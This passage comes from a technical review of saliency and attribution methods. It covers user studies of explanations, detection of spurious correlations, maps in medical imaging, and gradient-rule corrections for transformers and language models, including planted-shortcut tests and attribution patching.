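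### Noticing a wrong answer

The simplest fault to look for in a model is a single wrong prediction. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed 320 lay people a photograph, a ResNet-34's label for it and the model's confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Most participants also saw one of four explanations: a Grad-CAM map; a map from extremal perturbation, which searches for a small set of pixels that keeps the class score high; a map from a separate network that outlines the main object without using the classifier; or the three most similar training images from the predicted class.

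A third of the test images contained adversarial changes, and the classifier was wrong on two thirds overall. Participants' average accuracy was:

| Explanation | ImageNet (%) | Dog breeds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Object outline that ignores the classifier | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

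On ImageNet, the attribution maps barely helped people and did no better than the object outline. On dog breeds, extremal perturbation made people's performance significantly worse. In a follow-up with 11 machine-learning researchers, those who used similar images averaged 76.7% and those who used Grad-CAM averaged 68.0%, though the groups had only six and five people.

Heatmaps appear more helpful when the results are weighted to match the mix of easy and hard photographs in ImageNet, excluding adversarially altered images. With this weighting, accepting labels by a confidence threshold alone gives 80.8% accuracy, and people who saw only the confidence reached 84.8%. With each of the three kinds of heatmap, accuracy was about 6 to 8 points higher than with the threshold rule. But one of the three was the object outline, so some of this benefit may come from directing people's attention to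 the object rather than from explaining the classifier.

Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether people make better decisions when maps match human-drawn boxes more closely. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations between three measures of this match and participants' accuracy were 0.15 to 0.22. In the other cases they were between −0.12 and 0.07. These correlations cover only images that the classifier got right, where the correct decision is always to accept the label. They therefore show that a closer match is only weakly related to whether people accept a right answer. They don't show whether it helps people reject a wrong one.

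### Finding a flaw that nobody suspects

An auditor often needs to find a flaw in the model as a whole. Adebayo, who had earlier led the work on randomisation tests, studied this problem with Muelly and other colleagues in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They trained models to rely on a spurious cue, such as a hospital tag added to the hand X-rays of young children. They kept a flawed model only if adding the cue to other images changed its answer to the associated class more than 85% of the time, and kept a sound model only if this happened no more than 10% of the time.

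They then compared each method's maps of tagged images with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The first number in each cell is the structural similarity for the flawed model and the second is for the sound one:

| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
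| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

Maps of flawed models highlight the tag, especially those made with guided backpropagation. But maps of sound models highlight it too, so a bright tag doesn't safely show that the model relies on it. For dog breeds, the sound model's raw gradient map was closer to the ideal map than the flawed model's was. Adebayo and colleagues single out guided backpropagation for false alarms, but its scores for flawed and sound models are at least as far apart as those of most other methods.

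Saliency maps are less useful if the auditor has no images with the tag, because a map can't highlight a tag that isn't there. All the methods also performed poorly when the cue was a blurred background, even on images that contained it.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the participants had trained a model before, and only some received a warning about possible spurious cues. Without a warning, the median rating for the flawed model was 3 with SmoothGrad and 4 with no explanation. The maps may have raised some doubt, but participants did not clearly reject the model. Among SmoothGrad users, the median was 3 for the flawed model and 4 for the sound one, with or without a warning.

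Only participants given both a warning and a method called TCAV rejected the flawed model, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how strongly a user-chosen concept, such as a tag, affects the class score, so someone has to suspect the tag first.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) suggests more optimistically that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations, and proposes a score to measure how effective they are. But a person who sees only the flawed model's maps may not notice anything unusual, even if the flaw changes the maps measurably.

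### Maps in medicine

Medical studies often measure whether a map agrees with experts. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, compared eight methods on chest X-rays showing collapsed lungs or pneumonia. Their main score measures how well a map matches the annotated abnormality, and a perfect match scores 1. As a simple baseline, they averaged all the annotations in the training and validation data into a single mask and used it for every patient.

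For collapsed lungs, this average mask scored 0.142. The raw gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all scored significantly lower, while guided backpropagation did not differ significantly from it. The best method, XRAI, which adds up integrated gradients over regions of the image, scored 0.224. A network trained to mark the collapsed area scored 0.404. SmoothGrad's maps of the trained classifier matched the annotations no better than its maps of a network with random weights, and for pneumonia they matched less well.

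This is good evidence against using such maps to locate disease, but agreement with annotations doesn't show whether a map is faithful to the model. If a classifier recognised collapsed lungs by the chest drain that doctors use to treat them, a faithful map would highlight the drain and score low, while a map that wrongly highlighted the lung would score high. Arun and colleagues also ran a randomisation test, which checks whether a map depends on the model's learned weights, and guided backpropagation passed it once all the layers were randomised. They mention a study in which eye specialists rated guided backpropagation highly, but that doesn't show that its maps improve diagnosis.

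Some studies measure whether maps improve diagnosis. *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, a review, describes one in which ophthalmologists graded diabetic eye disease using a model's predictions and integrated gradients maps. They were more accurate with both than with the predictions alone or no help. However, accuracy fell for patients without the disease. One possible reason is that a map always highlights something, which can make a healthy eye look suspicious.

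*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Attribution maps more often improved clinicians' opinions of a system, while the maps' effect on decisions remained unclear. In several studies, explanations based on examples or concepts improved both opinions and decisions. In one study of 35 neurosurgeons, adding SmoothGrad to the model's prediction raised accuracy only from 87.7% to 88.5%. Ud Din and colleagues call the evidence methodologically fragile and rate any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias.

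### Does clarity mislead?

The argument against clear maps is that people accept them too easily. *AttributionLab* (2023) calls this confirmation bias: if a map highlights the object, we conclude that the network uses the object, although it may be using something else.

How much a map should change someone's mind about a model depends on how often a flawed model would produce the same map. Suppose a model is as likely to be flawed as sound, and a method highlights the object for 90% of sound models and 80% of flawed ones. Seeing the object highlighted then raises the probability that the model is sound only from 50% to 53%. Even a sharp outline of the object leaves the probability at 50% if the outline doesn't depend on the model.

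Nguyen and colleagues' results support part of this argument. People who saw the object outline did as well as those who saw real attribution maps, so the maps apparently gave them little extra information about the classifier. With most explanations, people tended to accept the classifier's labels more often. But people who saw the object outline rejected labels more often, so a clear picture of the object doesn't always make people more trusting.

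The argument for clearer maps is that people can't use a map they can't read. Nguyen and colleagues dropped the raw gradient and integrated gradients after a pilot study because the maps were too noisy to be useful. In the husky task, the most useful maps were the least complex, as measured by how well they compress as image files. The control map in that task wasn't based on the model and didn't help, so a map also had to contain information about the model to be useful.

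Clearer maps therefore seem to help most when people learn a model's rule from several examples, the rule involves a large region, and someone checks their predictions against the model's answers. In such a test, a misleading map lowers their score. Relying on clear maps is riskier when people decide whether to trust a model by checking that its map looks sensible, because this check doesn't detect a map that is clear but wrong.

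None of these studies isolates the effect of clarity, because SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM differ from the raw gradient in what they compute as well as in how they look. A better experiment would show one group a map and another group a blurred copy of it. The copy can't contain extra information about the model, so if the group with the blurred copy predicted the model's answers better, the blurred map must have helped by being easier to read.

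## Do these transformations work on transformers and language models?

Most of the experiments so far used convolutional networks and photographs. Language models and many newer image models are transformers, which process a sequence of tokens. In text, a token is a word or part of a word, and the model represents it by an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Gradients are as easy to compute for a transformer as for any other network, but turning them into a saliency map takes an extra step, and some transformer layers interfere with methods that multiply gradients by the input.

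### One number per token

The gradient has one entry for every number in a token's embedding, and a map needs one value per token. Two common ways to get it are the norm of the gradient and the dot product of gradient and embedding. For a token with gradient $g$ and embedding $e$, these are

$$\|g\| = \sqrt{\sum_k g_k^2}, \qquad g\cdot e = \sum_k g_k e_k.$$

Suppose a token's embedding is $e=(4,3)$ and the gradient of the score with respect to it is $g=(3,-4)$. The gradient's norm is $\sqrt{9+16}=5$, and its dot product with the embedding is $12-12=0$. The score rises by 5 per unit of distance if the embedding moves in the steepest direction, but it doesn't change if the embedding only becomes slightly longer or shorter. The norm therefore measures sensitivity. The dot product is gradient times input, summed over the embedding's dimensions, and it estimates the token's contribution compared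 with an embedding of zeros.

One saliency method can rank a token highest while another ranks it lowest. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the word "eastwood" in a film review. The gradient norm ranked it highest, integrated gradients put it in between, and gradient times input and LIME ranked it lowest.

The norm ranks tokens in the same order as the sum of squared gradients, so it also loses the sign. Some researchers have instead used the mean of the gradient's entries, which is −0.5 in the example. The mean keeps a sign, but it measures the effect of shifting every entry of the embedding by the same amount, and that direction has no obvious importance.

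### Planted shortcuts

To find out which maps are right, Bastings and colleagues planted words that they knew a classifier would rely on:

1. They added artificial examples to a dataset, making it 20% larger. Each contained invented tokens, and these tokens alone determined its label.
2. They trained one classifier on the enlarged dataset and another on the original.
3. They ran both on new artificial examples. The first got at least 99.7% right and the second 50%, so the first must have learned the shortcut.
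4. They computed maps for the first classifier and checked how many of the invented tokens came at the top.

In the simplest version, one token indicated the label. In a harder version, the token indicated the label only if a second token was present, and in a third, the order of two tokens determined the label. The datasets were short film reviews, long film reviews and Wikipedia comments that people had marked as toxic or not. The classifiers were BERT, a transformer, and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text in sequence.

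The table gives the share of invented tokens that each method put at the top, for one token in short reviews and for a token that needs a second one in long reviews:

| Method | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Mean gradient | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
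| Integrated gradients, zero reference | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Integrated gradients, special token as reference | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.77 |

The special token was BERT's mask token or the LSTM's token for unknown words.

For BERT, the gradient norm was clearly the best method. It scored at least 0.99 in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, even though some earlier work had rejected it because it has no sign. For the LSTM, it usually found only one of the two tokens, and in the toxic comments it found a single planted token only 37% of the time. Gradient times input was perfect for the LSTM's single tokens but poor for BERT. So a method that works on one architecture or kind of shortcut may not work as well on another. Bastings and colleagues also note that another team used the mean gradient on BERT and found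 single-token shortcuts in only 12–13% of cases, which they attribute to using the mean.

This is better evidence of faithfulness than most removal tests provide, because the classifier demonstrably relied on the planted tokens. But the test is still fairly easy, since real shortcuts rarely decide the label completely and a method can score well by finding a token without identifying which class the token favours. Each result also comes from a single training run.

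### Noise and paths between words

SmoothGrad and integrated gradients both evaluate the model at altered inputs. A photograph with added noise still resembles a photograph, but an embedding with added noise usually doesn't belong to any token. The same is true of a point halfway between the embedding of "good" and that of a mask token. The model wasn't trained on such inputs, so its gradient there may have little to do with how it handles text.

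It is also unclear how much noise to add, because embeddings have no fixed range and so the usual advice of 10–20% of the pixel range has no direct equivalent. Replacing whole tokens at random, as LIME does, avoids creating embeddings that match no token, but it changes the input much more. The choice of replacement also matters. For BERT, LIME usually did better with the token for unknown words than with the mask token, probably because the mask token did not appear when BERT was trained on the classification task.

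The reference input matters even more for integrated gradients. With BERT and one planted token in long reviews, the method scored 0.99 with the mask token as the reference and 0.28 with the padding token, which normally fills out short texts. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference, which is odd because more steps should bring the sum closer to the integral. The transformer's internal workings may be part of the reason.

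### What layer normalisation does to the gradient

Transformers repeatedly apply layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a list of numbers and divides by their standard deviation:

$$y_i = \frac{x_i-\mathrm{mean}(x)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(x)+\varepsilon}}.$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. The list (3, 3, 1, 1) becomes (1, 1, −1, −1), and so does its double, (6, 6, 2, 2). Because scaling the list has almost no effect on the output, the dot product of the gradient and the list is almost zero, whatever the later layers do. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) prove in *XAI for Transformers* that the total of gradient times input shrinks by a factor of $\varepsilon/(\varepsilon+\mathrm{Var}(x))$ at each normalization layer.

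Their remedy is to treat the divisor as a constant on the way back. The forward pass stays the same. Suppose the score is simply $y_1$, which is 1 for the list (3, 3, 1, 1):

| Backward pass | Gradient | Gradient times input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (0.5, −0.5, 0, 0) | (1.5, −1.5, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Constant divisor | (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25) | (2.25, −0.75, −0.25, −0.25) | 1 |

When the divisor is treated as a constant, the attributions add up to the score. In software, this takes one instruction that stops the gradient from passing through the divisor.

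The ordinary gradient is still correct, and it predicts the effect of small changes better than the altered gradient, which is meant for dividing up the score. If the first number rises from 3 to 3.1, the score rises by 0.048. The ordinary gradient predicts a rise of 0.05, and the altered one predicts 0.075.

When integrated gradients is applied to a normalisation layer, approximating the integral with a sum can miss most of the change in the output $y$, although the exact attributions add up to that change for any path. If the reference is zero, the variance is 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.00001, about 99% of the change occurs in the first 2% of the path, and a sum with 50 equal steps captures only about 3% of the total change. Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024) prove in *LibraGrad* that a fixed number of steps can't reliably avoid this problem.

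BERT normalises its embeddings before the first layer, which may explain some of its results in the shortcut tests. Integrated gradients with a zero reference scored the same as gradient times input in all nine combinations, as expected if the path mostly rescales embeddings and normalisation undoes the rescaling. The mean gradient would also work poorly, because adding the same amount to every entry changes nothing once the layer has subtracted the mean. The gradient's norm avoids both problems because it doesn't depend on any one direction.

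### What attention does to the gradient

In an attention layer, each token's new representation is a weighted average of information from other tokens. The model computes an attention score for each pair of tokens, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. A token can therefore affect the output both through the information it supplies and through the weights.

Gradient times input can overcount in a transformer because its layers multiply quantities that depend on the same input. In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) give the example of an input of 3 that one branch multiplies by 4 and another by 5. The product of the branches is $12\times15=180$, but gradient times input gives 360 because the product rule adds 180 for each branch. Dividing the gradient by 2 at the multiplication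 corrects the total.

The softmax can also hide a token's importance. Suppose three tokens have attention scores of 4, 4 and 0, and values of 1, 1 and 0. The output is 0.99. If we remove the first token, the softmax shifts its weight to the second, and the output is still 0.98. The output falls to 0 only if we remove both. The gradient with respect to the first score is only 0.0045, so either token looks irrelevant by itself. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. It resembles the example in the first section, where the score $x_1+x_2$ saturates at 1.

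Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) addresses this by recomputing the softmax at a higher temperature for the backward pass, which makes the weights more equal. At a temperature of 2, the small gradient in the example rises to about 0.030, or half that if the derivative includes the factor of 1/2 from the temperature. GIM also treats the divisor in layer normalisation as constant and halves the gradient at multiplications.

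The larger gradient estimates what would happen if several attention scores changed together. If only one changes, the tiny ordinary gradient is correct. Edin and colleagues acknowledge this and say their method assumes joint changes everywhere, which may be wrong for some inputs.

### The rules compared

Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights as constants too, so a token gets credit for the information it supplies but not for its effect on the attention weights. *LibraGrad* does the same. It also treats the gates in smooth activation functions as constants and halves the gradient where two branches of a layer are multiplied together. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) instead sends relevance back through the softmax and splits it equally between the factors at multiplications.

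In the tests by Ali and colleagues, who started from an empty text and restored the most relevant tokens first, the normalisation rule brought most of the gain. The score is the average probability of the correct class as tokens return, so higher is better:

| Method | Long film reviews | Short film reviews | Hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.673 | 0.664 | 0.640 |
| Gradient times input | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.772 |
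| With the attention rule | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.797 |
| With the normalisation rule | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.829 |
| With both rules | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.838 |

Mehri and colleagues found something similar on image transformers. They tested seven models, including versions of CLIP and SigLIP, which learned from captioned images, by deleting the highest-ranked parts of ImageNet photographs. The average deletion score, where higher is better, rose from 30.7 to 45.1 for gradient times input with the new rules. Integrated gradients scored 32.1, AttnLRP 44.9 and random deletion 25.4. The best method, which also adds up attributions from every layer and from the bias terms, rose from 40.6 to 64.2. On one model, removing only the normalisation rule lowered that method's score from 71.7 to 49.9, while removing only the attention rule lowered it to 65.2.

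The paper describes the improvement as universal, but its results contain exceptions. On X-rays, for example, the new rules lowered the deletion score of gradient times input from 25.5 to 21.6.

For language models, the widest comparison comes from Edin and colleagues, who tested seven models with up to 9 billion parameters on six datasets. One of their measures is comprehensiveness, which is higher when removing the top-ranked tokens does more damage to the prediction. Some of the results were:

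| Method | Llama-3.1 8B, yes/no questions | Llama-3.1 8B, fact checking | Qwen-2.5 1.5B, fact checking | Gemma-2 2B, fact checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| AttnLRP | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.61 | not available |
| GIM | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.42 |

AttnLRP and GIM usually scored well above the older methods and close to each other. Integrated gradients varied widely between models, with the best score on Gemma and almost zero on Qwen. Its reference was the embedding of a blank space, and a different one might change these results.

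The softmax correction, GIM's main new idea, contributed least. On the yes/no questions with Llama-3.2 1B, GIM scored 0.69, compared with 0.68 without the softmax correction, 0.45 without the halving and 0.36 without the constant divisor. Removing the softmax correction raised the score in some cases, such as from 0.51 to 0.62 for Qwen-2.5 1.5B on fact checking, and lowered it in others, so the correction's value seems to depend on the model and the task.

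*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) identifies the softmax rule in AttnLRP as a source of disagreement with leave-one-out, which removes one token at a time and records the effect. But leave-one-out can be misleading because of self-repair, where the rest of the model compensates for what was removed. Agreement with leave-one-out is a reason to prefer a method for estimating the effect of deleting one word, but not for finding every word that supports an answer.

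AttnLRP's result also depends on how the programmer writes the network. If the score is the product of three inputs, 2, 3 and 4, the equal-splitting rule divides the score of 24 into 6, 6 and 12 when the network multiplies the first two inputs first, and into 12, 6 and 6 when it multiplies the last two first. Both versions compute the same function, so ordinary gradients, and therefore integrated gradients, are the same for both.

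Published scores can also depend on the software. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that early implementations of Ali and colleagues' method applied the new rules only inside the attention blocks, and not to the activation functions elsewhere.

### How this differs from guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation also alters the backward pass, and its clean maps turned out to contain little information about the class. It blocks negative signals to show what excites a unit. The transformer rules are instead meant to make the attributions add up to the score, and they block or shrink signals that come from a division, a softmax or a multiplication.

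The transformer rules still let negative signals pass, so evidence against a class can still cancel evidence for it. In $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$, guided backpropagation gave the irrelevant feature $x_1$ a value of 1, but the transformer rules give it 0 because this score contains none of the operations they change. Mehri and colleagues show maps that separate two animals in the same photograph, a check that guided backpropagation tends to fail, although these are selected examples.

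A map can add up to the score without being faithful. For example, it could give the whole score to the first token. Sarpong and Commey count the conservation rule, which determines what a method preserves as it works backward through the model, among the assumptions that give an attribution its meaning. The better argument for these rules is that they also do well in deletion tests, but those tests have the weaknesses described earlier.

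### Gradient approximations to activation patching

The same methods can measure the importance of parts of a model instead of parts of its input. In activation patching, researchers run a model on two texts that differ in a crucial detail, such as a person's name. They then repeat the first run with one internal activation copied from the second and record the change in the output. They use this to find a circuit, a small set of components and connections that together perform a task.

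Patching every connection separately takes one run for each, which is too slow for a large model. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. For a connection from component $i$ to component $j$, the estimate is

$$(a_i-\tilde a_i)\cdot\frac{\partial z}{\partial h_j},$$

where $a_i$ and $\tilde a_i$ are the activations of component $i$ in the two runs, $h_j$ is the input to component $j$, and $z$ is the output. This is a one-step version of integrated gradients inside the network, with the second text as the reference.

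Like the raw gradient, EAP misses an activation's effect where the output has levelled off. A version of it, EAP-IG, corrects this by averaging the gradient along a path between the two runs.

Edin and colleagues compared these methods on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which builds circuits of different sizes from each method's ranking and measures how well they perform the task. The average scores over eleven combinations of model and task were:

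| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.27 |
| EAP | 0.93 |
| EAP-IG, path between activations | 1.30 |
| EAP-IG, path between inputs | 1.56 |
| EAP with GIM's backward rules | 2.13 |

Averaging along a path therefore helps here, and more consistently than it did for input tokens. This may be partly because the reference is a real text that the model can process normally, rather than a row of zeros or blanks.

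A higher score on the benchmark does not necessarily mean a more accurate estimate of patching, though. On a multiple-choice task with Qwen-2.5 0.5B, exact patching scored 0.85, EAP-IG with a path between inputs 1.16 and GIM 2.47. If components can stand in for one another, a ranking based on single patches may miss them all. A score above 1 means that the circuits on average do the task better than the whole model, which can happen when they leave out components that work against the right answer. The benchmark's other measure, which penalises any departure from the full model's behaviour, is more relevant to explaining what the model actually does, and on it GIM and EAP-IG performed about equally well.

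### Squared and smoothed gradients

The main comparisons by Bastings, Ali, Mehri, Edin and their colleagues leave out SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, so they give no evidence on whether averaging over noise improves saliency maps for language models. The success of the gradient norm on BERT doesn't answer this question either, because the norm combines squared gradients across the dimensions of one token's embedding at a single input, while SmoothGrad-Squared averages squared gradients over many noisy inputs.

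There is a little evidence from images. In Muzellec and colleagues' tests on one vision transformer, an image classifier, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad scored higher than SmoothGrad and the raw gradient. None of the models in this section's tables is a vision-language model that writes answers about pictures.

*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses the average squared gradient in transformers that forecast time series, but averages it over real data instead of noise, which avoids impossible inputs. To save computation, it replaces the squared gradient with the average size of an AttnLRP attribution, on the assumption that both rank the inputs in the same order. The rankings can differ. If a score is $x_1+2x_2$ and the typical sizes of the inputs are 10 and 1, the average attributions are about 10 and 2, which ranks $x_1$ first, while the squared gradients are 1 and 4, which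 ranks $x_2$ first.

The planted shortcuts would be a good test for the noise-averaged methods, since the right answer is known and each map takes only a few dozen backward passes. The test should include several noise levels in the embeddings and a check that the classifier still follows the shortcut on the noisy copies.
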